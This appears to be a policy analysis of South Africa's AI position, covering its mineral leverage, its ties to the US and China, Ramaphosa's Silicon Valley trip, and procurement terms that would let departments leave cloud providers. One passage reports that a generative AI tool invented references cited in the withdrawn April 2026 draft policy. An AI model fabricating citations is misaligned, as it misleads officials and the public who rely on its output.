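Carmakers use platinum, palladium and rhodium to clean exhaust gases. In AI, platinum-group metals matter more for storage than for processors. Data centres keep most of their data on hard disks, whose magnetic layers contain platinum and ruthenium. An Nvidia processor is mainly silicon and copper, so a platinum shortage would hurt Nvidia far less than Toyota.

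Ruthenium is the closest thing South Africa has to gallium, the chip metal whose export China restricted. South African mines produce most of the world's supply as a by-product of platinum and earn relatively little from it, so withholding it would cost them little. This would affect the American disk makers Seagate and Western Digital. But the world uses only tens of tonnes a year, so buyers can stockpile it, and data centres could move some data to flash drives at a higher price.

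China's restrictions on gallium worked because Chinese companies refine nearly all of it. South Africa has a similar strength in platinum, since Valterra, Impala Platinum and Sibanye-Stillwater refine most of their metal at home. They sell it to catalyst makers such as Johnson Matthey in Britain and BASF in Germany, and to buyers in Japan, the United States and China. An embargo would therefore affect Japanese and European car factories, including those in the European Union, South Africa's largest trading partner, long before it affected an American AI company. It would also threaten well over 100,000 South African mining jobs.

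South Africa exports most of its manganese as ore, mainly to China, where smelters turn it into alloys for steel. Withholding it would put more pressure on Beijing than on Washington, but perhaps not for long. In March 2024 a cyclone closed one of the world's largest manganese mines, on Groote Eylandt in Australia. Ore prices roughly doubled by midyear, then fell back by autumn as other mines sold more and steelmakers bought less.

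South Africa's platinum-group metals give it some influence in Washington. When the Trump administration put tariffs on South African goods in 2025, it exempted these metals, presumably because American factories needed them. The exemption helps protect the mines, but it doesn't show that Washington would give up control over chips to keep the metals coming.

### Adams's case for leverage

Adams argued in April 2026 that South Africa is the one developing country with enough bargaining power to get "genuinely different terms" from foreign AI companies. Adams points to the Bushveld Complex, which is the world's largest deposit of platinum-group metals, Africa's largest data-centre market, worth $2.16 billion in 2024 by one estimate, and strong sunshine that could power more data centres. American and Chinese companies are already competing for South African customers. Adams concludes that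 the government is wasting its bargaining power by asking for nothing, and should give investors access to the market only if they accept minimum terms.

Minerals are the weakest part of this argument. Adams is careful at first, calling the metals critical to "parts of" the supply chains for chips and data centres, but later writes that South Africa "digs up the minerals that make AI possible". The later claim is true of hard disks, up to a point, but not of the processors and models that South Africa most needs and that Washington can withhold. Minerals also give South Africa little leverage over the companies it wants terms from, because Microsoft and Huawei buy little platinum directly.

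Energy does not yet give South Africa much bargaining power either. Data centres need power day and night, and the country had years of rolling blackouts until recently. Other sunny countries, such as Morocco and the Gulf states, can also offer investors solar power, in some cases with much more money to back the offer.

Market size is a better argument, although a $2.16 billion market is large only by African standards. The $300 million Microsoft plans to spend is less than half of one per cent of the roughly $80 billion it set out to spend on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year. The company could leave South Africa without much damage to its profits, but it would be reluctant to, because it has already spent far more than $300 million there and would be leaving its customers to Amazon, Google and Huawei. That competition gives the government some leverage to ask for things that cost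 a supplier little, such as a clear right for customers to take their data elsewhere. It would have much less success asking Microsoft to guarantee a supply of the newest models, because Microsoft cannot overrule White House restrictions.

Adams also thinks that terms won by South Africa would set a precedent for the rest of Africa. That may make them harder to win, because a supplier that makes a concession to South Africa can expect Kenya and Nigeria to ask for the same, which gives it a reason to refuse even a minor one. Several African governments might solve this by negotiating together, which would also give suppliers a much larger market to lose.

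Metals could still be a useful offer. American officials want manganese that has not passed through China, and South Africa has one of the few plants outside China that make the pure metal. Pretoria could offer long-term supply to buyers who help pay for more refining, perhaps with money from the proposed Pax Silica minerals fund. Chinese companies could bid for the same projects. Such a deal would bring South Africa factories and jobs. But a promise of chips would need a separate agreement with Washington, and a later administration could still change the export rules.

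## Has South Africa treated Washington and Beijing alike?

South Africa deals with both countries, but not in the same way. It has courted companies from both, the American ones more publicly in 2026, but its AI plans with other governments are mostly with Beijing. On 11 November 2026 a South African deputy minister was in Wuhan, discussing an AI training centre with the Chinese government. Three days later President Ramaphosa arrived in California to court American technology companies.

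Malatsi said South Africa would not align with either country, not that it would treat them identically, so a lopsided list of agreements doesn't prove him wrong. It would count against him if Pretoria had accepted Chinese offers while refusing similar American ones. There is no sign of that so far, partly because Washington seems to have offered little.

### Memoranda and plans with Beijing

Malatsi toured Beijing, Shenzhen and Shanghai in July 2025. *South Africa, China to collab on AI research and innovation* (Mzekandaba, 2025) reports that the two governments agreed to advance a proposed memorandum of understanding (a written statement of intent) on using AI in fields such as agriculture and public services. It is unclear whether they signed it. When South Africa's science department described further AI talks with China in November 2026, it traced them to the 2024 partnership and did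 not mention the memorandum. The memorandum may still have been a draft, or the science department may have left it out because Malatsi's department had negotiated it.

Malatsi also wanted money and equipment. His delegation told the Export-Import Bank of China, a state bank, that South Africa urgently needed more finance for broadband in remote areas. It discussed satellite internet with the state-owned China Satellite Network Company, and he visited Huawei and the phone maker Honor as part of a campaign to provide pupils and entrepreneurs with smart devices. In Shanghai the delegation attended the conference where China proposed WAICO. Malatsi, who belongs to the business-friendly Democratic Alliance, was as willing as his ANC colleagues to do business with the Chinese state a year before he talked about neutrality.

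Blade Nzimande, the science minister, has dealt with Beijing more often since then. In September 2026 South Africa was Country of Honour, or featured guest, at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai, which China's science ministry organises with the city. Nzimande listed AI, joint research centres, quantum computing and cybersecurity among the areas where the two countries would work more closely, according to Xinhua's *South African minister calls for deeper sci-tech cooperation with China* (2026). SAnews' *China seeks deeper science and innovation cooperation with SA* (2026) reported that his Chinese counterpart, Yin Hejun, told the forum that South Africa's prominent role showed how much it valued the relationship.

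China also wants support on the rules for AI. At an open-science conference just before the forum, a Chinese research official, Li Xiuquan, promoted open-source technology and shared datasets for developing countries. allAfrica's *China Seeks Deeper AI Cooperation With Global South* (2026) describes China's aim as partly to shape international AI governance. South Africa could accept the datasets without endorsing Beijing's position on governance, though as a featured guest it may find it awkward to object to that position.

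The Wuhan plan is the furthest along. Deputy science minister Nomalungelo Gina and China's vice minister Zhang Guangjun discussed an "Artificial Intelligence Talent Development and Innovation Centre" in South Africa, which would train people and work with Chinese institutions. A Chinese technical team will visit for a preliminary assessment, according to the Department of Science, Technology and Innovation's *South Africa (SA), China widen cooperation in artificial intelligence*. The department gave no cost, site or opening date.

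Huawei has already signed a two-year memorandum with the Department of Employment and Labour to train senior civil servants and the public in AI, according to ITWeb's *Huawei SA, labour dept sign AI skills deal* (1 December 2026). Senior civil servants approve budgets and tenders, so a supplier has an interest in being the one who explains AI to them. Microsoft has the same interest, and in January 2025 it said it would train a million South Africans in AI and cybersecurity.

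### The quarrel with Washington

South Africa's relations with the American government worsened over the same period. *South Africa prepares for possible exclusion from US-Africa trade deal* (Addamah, 2026) recounts how the Trump administration cut aid and accused Pretoria of discriminating against white Afrikaners, which Pretoria denies. In November 2025 the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit of the G20, a forum of the world's largest economies. Trump then said he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit in Florida. Washington had made new technologies a theme of its G20 presidency, so South Africa would lose a regular chance to discuss AI with American officials.

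On 2 November 2026 Trump gave notice that he would remove South Africa from the African Growth and Opportunity Act (AGOA) on 1 January 2027, according to allAfrica's *Trump Trade Axe Hangs Over South African Exporters* (2026). AGOA lets eligible African countries export many goods to the United States duty-free. About 10 per cent of South Africa's exports to the United States used it in 2025, according to SAnews' *SA-US trade continues despite withdrawal of AGOA benefits* (2026). South Africa had already spent part of the year trying to reverse a new 12.5 per cent American tariff linked to forced labour. In *SA unlikely to reverse Trump’s new 12.5% US tariff*, Fabricius (2026) thought the tariff had more to do with American trade politics than with forced labour.

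None of this affects AI directly, because AGOA covers goods that South Africa sells, and losing it will not change what Altron pays for an Nvidia processor. But the dispute is evidence of how much bargaining power South Africa has. Trade minister Parks Tau said in October that Pretoria had made generous offers over the past year. In SAnews' *SA responds to US decision on AGOA benefits withdrawal* (2026), he described a partnership that would include processing critical minerals in South Africa. If minerals were part of those offers, they were not enough to keep the country's AGOA benefits, and chips would be much harder to get. Pretoria held firm too, with Tau saying that some national principles were not open to negotiation.

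Malatsi has meanwhile tried to make it easier for at least one large American company to operate in South Africa. In May 2025 he published a draft policy to let foreign telecoms companies invest in local programmes instead of giving up 30 per cent of their South African business to historically disadvantaged people, as licensing rules required. Members of Parliament accused him of writing it for Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. He denied it. Two months later, in China, he discussed satellite internet with a Chinese state company.

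### A week in Silicon Valley

Ramaphosa arrived in Silicon Valley on 14 November, twelve days after the AGOA notice. About 300 people went with him, including eight or nine ministers (the counts differ), business leaders, researchers and 27 students. The South African Government called the trip a "learning visit" in *President Cyril Ramaphosa arrives in Silicon Valley* (2026). The table's dates for the first three days come from the programme in Newzroom dot Africa's *Ramaphosa to lead South African delegation to Silicon Valley* (2026). SAnews' *President explores deeper AI, technology partnerships with Silicon Valley giants* (2026) covers the company visits that followed.

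| Date | Host | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November | Semafor, a news company | A conference on Silicon Valley and the world |
| 17 November | Stanford University | A public conversation and a robotics laboratory |
| 18 November | South Africa itself, in San Jose | A conference to attract investment |
| 19 November | Google and its parent, Alphabet | Small businesses, cloud investment, AI infrastructure |
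| 19 November | Cisco, which makes network equipment | Digital government and cybersecurity |
| 20 November | Palo Alto Networks, a security company | A presentation on AI |
| 20 November | Microsoft | Data sovereignty, skills, AI in government |

Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list of company visits, although Nvidia's chips would be the hardest part of South Africa's AI systems to replace. The delegation may have met them earlier in the week. Ramaphosa said in San Jose that it had already visited some of the world's leading technology companies, but he did not name them.

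At Microsoft, Ramaphosa said South Africa was "very focused on data sovereignty" and welcomed the company's recognition that countries want control over their data. But American courts could still order Microsoft to hand over data it holds in Johannesburg. The company then demonstrated the AI tools it uses in customer support, saying that its staff could now handle 9 to 12 per cent more cases and that AI had saved it several hundred million dollars. This was an odd thing to celebrate with a South African president, because call centres serving foreign customers are one of the country's more successful sources of new jobs.

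Ramaphosa made his main demand at Stanford. He said South Africa now had spare electricity and wanted data centres, including those that Americans did not want at home. But he said investors should expect a country that wanted to take part in the whole value chain, and "not just to have data centres planted in South Africa", according to allAfrica's *South Africa Is More Than a Data Centre Host* (2026). He attached no figure for local research, training or ownership, so a company could build a data centre, fund a few scholarships and reasonably claim to have met the demand.

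In San Jose he gave a broader reason, warning that countries without their own computing infrastructure and scientific skills risk growing dependence on technology from elsewhere (*Address by President Cyril Ramaphosa*, 2026). He said Africa had too often exported minerals and imported the finished products at much greater cost. That argument applies equally to Chinese and American suppliers, and he seems not to have singled out either. He also spoke of what South Africa could offer "Silicon Valley, the United States and the global technology industry", which was warm language about a country that had just withdrawn its trade preferences.

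SAnews' account of the company meetings mentions no signed agreement or promised sum. It reported elsewhere that business leaders had proposed a R100 million fund (under $6 million) for the country's AI ambitions, but that would pay for very little computing. Ramaphosa had told the Stanford audience that he hoped to go home "with a bag full of investments", but the trip had produced no publicly announced investments by early December. That was only two weeks later, though, and a company that wants to build a data centre has to find land and power first. Some of the conversations may lead to investments in 2027.

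The main result was Ramaphosa's instruction to his own government on 20 November to write a national AI action plan within 90 days, led by a small team under the Presidency. SAnews' *President gives government 90 days to develop national AI action plan* (2026) lists the priorities as better public services, investment in AI infrastructure, stronger local capabilities and preparation for the risks. Ramaphosa wants South Africa to export computing to the rest of Africa and beyond. Such a business could well attract Chinese customers, and would then face the American limit on renting advanced chips to them.

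### The signing in San Francisco

Ramaphosa's delegation held its first gathering in California on 15 November, the day ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. The mayor of Santa Clara welcomed Ramaphosa, according to eNCA's *Ramaphosa visits US to explore AI opportunities* (2026). Santa Clara is only about 70 kilometres from San Francisco.

It is unclear whether any South African official discussed the declaration with the Americans. SAnews' reports on the company visits and the closing meeting do not mention it or name any federal official among the people Ramaphosa met, but they would be unlikely to cover a private conversation with a State Department official. If Ramaphosa avoided the subject, he was doing what Malatsi had described in August, seeking American technology and investment while staying out of the American pact.

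### Critics of the trip

Redi Tlhabi, an international relations strategist, was due to moderate an event during the visit but was stranded in Washington. In *Beyond photo ops*, an opinion article for Daily Maverick, Tlhabi (2026) argued that the president owed the public a clear explanation of why so many ministers had to go and what the country would gain. She also argued that any AI deal should protect sovereignty, jobs, data and the public interest. She published the article on 15 November, before most of the meetings, so she could not yet judge the visit's results.

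*South Africa needs an AI readiness strategy* (2026), a Mail & Guardian opinion article from 28 November, was written after the results were known. It accepts that the visit was "not inherently misguided", but says that specialists could have attended the workshops and reported to cabinet, leaving the president to negotiate. It says that "exposure is not capability" and that the government should first have assessed what AI skills, data and equipment the country had and what it lacked.

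The second point is stronger, and it applies to China as well. A government that doesn't know what it lacks can't easily tell whether an offer is useful or just convenient. China is offering the Wuhan centre, and a Chinese team will carry out the preliminary assessment. The complaint about ministers is weaker, since chief executives such as Cisco's Chuck Robbins, who hosted Ramaphosa himself, are less likely to make time for a delegation of specialists.

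Others objected to the timing. The ANC had just done badly in local elections and parties were negotiating coalitions. The commentator Z. Thando Nzimande (2026), in *A luxurious Silicon Valley trip*, complained that the government was courting the United States while water, electricity and roads were failing.

The government mostly justified the visit in advance. Presidential spokesperson Vincent Magwenya said on 12 November that it would help South Africa learn from the leaders in AI, understand the risks and work out suitable policy, according to SAnews' *President to lead delegation to Silicon Valley* (2026). That explains the purpose of the visit but not why 300 people went. Ramaphosa came closer to justifying the delegation's size on the last day, when he said the mission would have failed if the delegation returned with contacts and ideas "but without a programme to translate them into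 practical results". By that test, nobody can judge the trip until the action plan appears in February 2027.

### Companies and governments

A meeting with Microsoft commits South Africa to much less than an agreement with another government, and the two records look quite different.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Company visits | Malatsi at Huawei and Honor, 2025 | Ramaphosa and ministers at Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, 2026 |
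| Recent company agreement | Huawei's training memorandum | None named after the visit |
| AI plans with the government | A proposed memorandum and a planned training centre | None known |
| International AI grouping | Founding member of WAICO | Outside Pax Silica |

South Africa has been fairly even-handed with American and Chinese companies. The president gave several days of his time to the American companies, which already supply most of the country's AI, and Huawei got a memorandum on training. The comparison is imperfect because some of the Chinese organisations Malatsi met are state-owned, so a loan or satellite contract with them would also be a deal with Beijing.

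South Africa has clearly leaned towards China in its dealings with the two governments. In November 2025, Van Nieuwkerk judged that it was unlikely to reach an accommodation with the Trump administration in the short term.

Pretoria chose part of that imbalance by voluntarily becoming a founding member of WAICO and promising to help get the organisation running. But it also signed agreements with Washington when relations were better, including a trade and investment framework in 1999, and Tau was still asking for a deal after the AGOA notice. China kept inviting South African ministers while the United States was removing trade preferences, so South Africa would probably have signed more agreements with China even if it had wanted equal numbers.

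South Africa's response to an American offer would show how much of the imbalance is its own choice. The State Department could propose an AI memorandum on farming and public services, as modest as the Chinese one, without asking South Africa to leave WAICO. If South Africa refused, Malatsi's claim would be hard to defend. Until the United States makes such an offer, American officials deciding whether to trust South Africa with advanced chips may pay more attention to its agreements with Beijing than to the president's week in California.

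## What domestic policy would neutrality need?

South Africa can stay on good terms with Washington and Beijing and still have hospitals and ministries that cannot switch suppliers. Whether they can switch depends largely on purchasing rules, which the government could write without asking either power. The draft AI policy of April 2026 mentioned the country's dependence on American and Chinese hardware but contained almost nothing about the terms for buying it.

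### What the draft said

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) advises the government to work with international cloud providers and use computing capacity abroad, partly to spare the local electricity supply (p. 46). It then presents "a contrary view" that relying on foreign infrastructure puts sensitive South African data at risk and that the country should invest in its own. The same passage calls for plans to "reduce the country's current hardware dependence on the US and China".

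When TechCentral quoted the passage in April, it left out the words "a contrary view is that", which made the warning look like settled policy. Cabinet had approved a text that gave both views without choosing between them. The draft gives no method, deadline or cost for reducing the country's dependence.

| Subject | What the draft proposed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Local computing | A national data centre, shared supercomputers and regional "AI factories" | Who would pay, and whose chips they would use |
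| Foreign cloud providers | Partnerships | The terms |
| Data | Protecting "data sovereignty in public procurement" | Which data must stay in the country, and who holds the encryption keys |
| Procurement | Direct purchases from small, youth-led and women-led firms, and public tracking of AI purchases | A department's right to leave a supplier |
| Choice of technology | "Technology neutrality", so the policy would not prescribe products or providers | What to do if everyone picks the same provider |

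Technology neutrality is an old idea in telecoms regulation and has little to do with Malatsi's foreign policy. It means the state sets the goal and lets buyers choose the product. That suits a country that wants to buy from both sides, but it won't keep both suppliers in the market if most departments choose Microsoft. A rule requiring every supplier to let customers leave would still be technologically neutral, because it would apply to Microsoft and Huawei alike.

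The draft marks five items "OPTION": broad principles instead of detailed rules, "guardrails" for organisations that use AI, a "Just AI" approach aimed at inequality, new laws for particular sectors, and a licence requirement for high-risk AI systems. All five concern how the state should regulate AI, not who supplies it. The sector laws come closest to addressing supply because they could cover infrastructure companies, but the draft puts legal protections for applications first.

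Cabinet could have settled all five of these options and still had no terms to put to Microsoft or Huawei, so Adams seems mistaken in describing them as where South Africa could apply its bargaining power. But Adams is right that the draft set no minimum terms for large cloud investments. It even proposed "favourable terms for locally based data centres" in the country's energy planning, without requiring anything from their owners in return.

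### The withdrawal and the redraft

The draft policy cited articles that did not exist. The news site News24 found them, and TechCentral counts at least six among the 67 references, invented by a generative AI tool. Editors of three journals confirmed that they had never published the articles cited. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), at least 10 per cent of the academic sources were invented. Malatsi withdrew the draft 16 days after publication and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

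The formal notice of withdrawal came only on 12 June, two days after the original deadline for public comment. By then the department had suspended two officials, according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026).

In May, Malatsi appointed an independent panel to rebuild the policy. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at Wits University in Johannesburg, chairs the panel, whose members include the computer scientist Vukosi Marivate, Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa, and the lawyer Heather Irvine. They have to base the new text on the best available evidence and fit it to the country's priorities.

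The department originally planned to send the redraft to cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027, but that plan has slipped. In late October the panel was working towards a 30 November deadline, with the text due at cabinet by March 2027 and public comment only after that, according to *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026). It is unclear whether the panel met the November deadline. *South Africans Won't See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the department will not release the text until cabinet approves it for comment.

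If cabinet approves the redraft in March and allows 60 days for comment, as it did last time, a final policy is very unlikely to appear before mid-2027. The National Treasury sets the rules for government purchasing and could issue standard contract clauses now, without waiting for the policy. The president could direct it to do so in the AI action plan due in February.

### Contracts that a department can leave

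Suppose the Department of Social Development puts its disability grant appeals on a foreign company's cloud for five years. It can leave only if it can take its data with it, so the contract should oblige the provider to return the data in a format that another company's software can read. Besides the appeals, that data has to include the department's search index, its record of who may see which file, and the corrections its staff have made to the summaries.

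Cloud companies usually charge customers for moving data out. At list prices of roughly 10 to 15 US cents a gigabyte, moving 100 terabytes would cost $10,000 to $15,000. Google, Amazon and Microsoft said in 2024 that they would waive the charge for customers who leave altogether, so engineers' time is usually the larger expense. If the department has paid to adapt a closed model to its own work, it can keep the examples it used for training, but the adapted model has to stay with the supplier.

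Exit terms set how much notice the customer must give before leaving, how long the old provider keeps the service running, what help it gives the new one, and when it deletes its copies. The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, limits the notice period to two months and normally allows 30 days for the move. As passed in 2023, it also bans switching charges from 12 January 2027. South Africa could copy much of this fairly cheaply, because Microsoft, Amazon and Google already have to comply in Europe.

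Keeping the freedom to switch suppliers would still cost the department money. Cloud companies can cut the price of rented computers by around half for customers who commit for three years, and a department that insists on the right to leave at two months' notice may lose that discount. It could make long commitments for routine computing, which it will need anyway, and keep short terms for AI, where prices and products change quickly.

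Exit terms also help only if the departure is orderly. When Washington ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access in June, customers got neither two months' notice nor help with the move. A department that wants protection from such an order needs a recent copy of its data with another company and a second model it has already tested. It could run one service on the backup for a day each year, which would take some staff time and probably reveal practical problems such as forgotten passwords.

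Open standards make all of this easier. A standard is open if any company can build products that follow it, so software written for one product also works with another. Many programs that run open-weight models accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's service. A developer who sticks to that format can replace GPT with DeepSeek by changing an address and a few settings, then checking the answers. The same applies to databases and server management software. The drawback is that the department must do without convenient tools that only one supplier offers, such as Huawei's document search, or build replacements.

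In 2007 South Africa's cabinet adopted a policy of preferring open-source software, but departments mostly kept using Microsoft's. Staff already knew Microsoft's programs, documents from outside arrived in its formats, and managers faced no penalty for renewing the licence. A preference in the new AI policy could easily have as little effect, so the Treasury would do better to require portability in every tender and make departments explain in writing any exception they want.

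Standard clauses have mattered more since Malatsi changed the buying rules in 2025. Departments can now bypass the State Information Technology Agency, which used to handle most of their technology purchases, when it is slower or more expensive. The change was a sensible response to a slow agency, but a small department may now negotiate with Microsoft or Huawei by itself.

Treasury rules would not help a bank or a mining company, and businesses buy much of the country's AI. Parliament could give every customer the right to leave a provider, as the EU did. It could do this in the dedicated AI Act that TechCentral reported MPs were considering in November.

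### Public computers and local models

A right to leave a provider is of little use without an alternative. The government could create one by owning some computing capacity, or paying for a share of a local company's, and renting it to departments, universities and small firms. In February the finance minister, Enoch Godongwana, put data centres on the same footing as electricity, ports and transport networks for the first time, according to TechCentral. That could help attract private investment, but it does not commit the state to buying chips.

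Five hundred of Nvidia's latest processors might cost around $30 million (R540 million) with servers and networking. Electricity could add $1 million a year, and the chips would need replacing after about five years. By these rough estimates, the R100 million fund that business leaders proposed after the California trip would buy fewer than 100 such processors. The machines would also have to stay busy, because an underused public data centre is an expensive way to gain independence and South Africa has plenty of other uses for the money.

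Public ownership would protect departments from a cloud company that raised its prices or withdrew. It would not reduce the country's dependence on American hardware, because the obvious chips to buy are Nvidia's. The government could also buy some of Huawei's Ascend chips to learn how to use them, despite Washington's warning against them. The legal risk might be acceptable for a small research cluster in a separate building, but much less so for a system that pays grants.

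Adams prefers open-weight models that run on local hardware, and cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that they are likely the only realistic way for countries to get AI under their own control. Operators can test one version and keep using it until they have checked a newer one. But someone in South Africa then has to do the work a supplier would otherwise do, including repairing faults, blocking misuse and deciding when to upgrade.

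Departments would have to share such a service to justify its cost. At the August prices that Pillai compared, a service that cost $100,000 a year would need about 37 jobs the size of the grant appeals to match the cost of using GPT-5.5, and about 240 to match the cheapest Chinese models. The whole government could probably find 240 such jobs but a single department could not, which is a good reason for the Treasury or the Presidency to organise the service centrally.

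Medical records and tax returns justify the extra cost of this protection, but a clerk improving the wording of a press release can use whatever is cheapest. The draft included a general commitment to data sovereignty but no guidance for officials on which files need protection.

### Terms for investments above R500 million

Adams's larger proposal concerns the companies that build data centres. It draws on a policy analysis, submitted to Malatsi's department, that recommended mandatory minimum terms for foreign investments in computing infrastructure above R500 million, or about $30 million. The analysis also called for operators to report computing capacity above a certain size, and for a national safety institute to monitor the build-up of powerful AI. It proposed that the government designate "champion" sectors, where South Africa would assemble data to train its own models.

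R500 million is a fairly low threshold for a data centre, as some existing projects show.

| Investment | Would the minimum terms apply? |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's R5.4 billion expansion | Yes, at more than ten times the threshold |
| The cloud with 400 Nvidia B300 chips | Hard to say, since the chips and servers alone might cost about R430 million |
| Altron's AI factory | No, because Altron is South African |
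| Huawei's three existing data centres | Probably only if Huawei expanded them |

A company could try to avoid the terms by splitting one project into several, so the government would have to count them together. It would also have to decide whether a South African company with foreign shareholders counts as foreign. Exempting a local company such as Altron is harder to justify, because a department can become as dependent on its Nvidia chips and American software as on Microsoft's, and a customer's right to leave should not depend on the supplier's nationality.

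Adams mentions guarantees of data sovereignty and conditions on technology transfer, in which the investor passes on skills or designs. Training local engineers would be a modest request, but Microsoft could not hand over chip designs where the chips are Nvidia's. A useful rule would therefore specify the transfers required, such as a number of engineers trained to run the data centre without foreign staff, or a share of computing time for universities.

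Adams also wants large providers to accept four duties from *Governing Through the Cloud*, a framework by the research group GovAI. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of how customers use their machines, check that customers follow safety rules, and cut off those that don't. These duties could help stop dangerous uses of AI, but they would not help anyone change supplier. They could make a department more dependent, since a foreign company would be watching its use of the system and would have an official reason to cut off its access. South Africa would need to limit what the records contain and give customers a quick appeal to a local court.

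### How strict the terms should be

Adams argues that without a procurement policy, neutrality leaves the choice to the vendors and forfeits the country's options. This is mostly right about the public sector, where free training and a cheap first year can lock a ministry in before anyone has compared suppliers. But Adams overstates how quickly this happens. Businesses can still change models within weeks, and most government work does not yet depend on AI.

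The technology investor Stafford Masie took nearly the opposite view of the draft. In an open letter on TechCentral, he warned that South Africa risked "regulating away" its part in the global AI economy by putting governance ahead of investment in infrastructure. His worry is understandable, because the draft would have created seven new institutions, including an ethics board and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. But the draft set no minimum terms for investors, so his criticism is a stronger argument against new agencies than against a clause that lets a hospital retrieve its files.

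Some conditions keep companies out. Starlink had not entered the South African market when Malatsi proposed relaxing the 30 per cent ownership rule in 2025. Microsoft and Amazon met the country's general empowerment rules by funding local programmes instead of selling shares, and kept building. The comparison is loose, because satellite licences and cloud services come under different rules, but it suggests that large companies accept spending obligations more readily than a loss of ownership.

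Rules that keep data in the country can also reduce a buyer's choice of suppliers. South Africa's 2021 draft policy on data and cloud would have made data generated in the country South African property. Companies objected, and the final 2024 version was much milder. A strict rule would hurt Microsoft, Amazon and Huawei least, since they already have data centres in South Africa. A smaller European company that served the country from Frankfurt would have to build a data centre in South Africa or leave the market, and the government would have fewer competing suppliers to bargain with.

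The American government may also retaliate. In August 2025 Donald Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. A rule for foreign investments above R500 million would mainly affect American companies, because they are spending the most. South Africa could instead apply the terms to every large data centre, local or foreign. That would be easier to defend in Washington and would give Altron's customers the same protection.

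The government could most safely begin with its own contracts. Customers commonly ask for a right to leave and require suppliers to return their data, and a company that objects can decline to bid. Terms for private investors need more care, and the government could start by attaching them to benefits it already wants to give. If a company wants favourable electricity terms for a data centre, it could agree to publish its exit terms and reserve some capacity for local users. A company that rejected these conditions could still build at the normal price for power.
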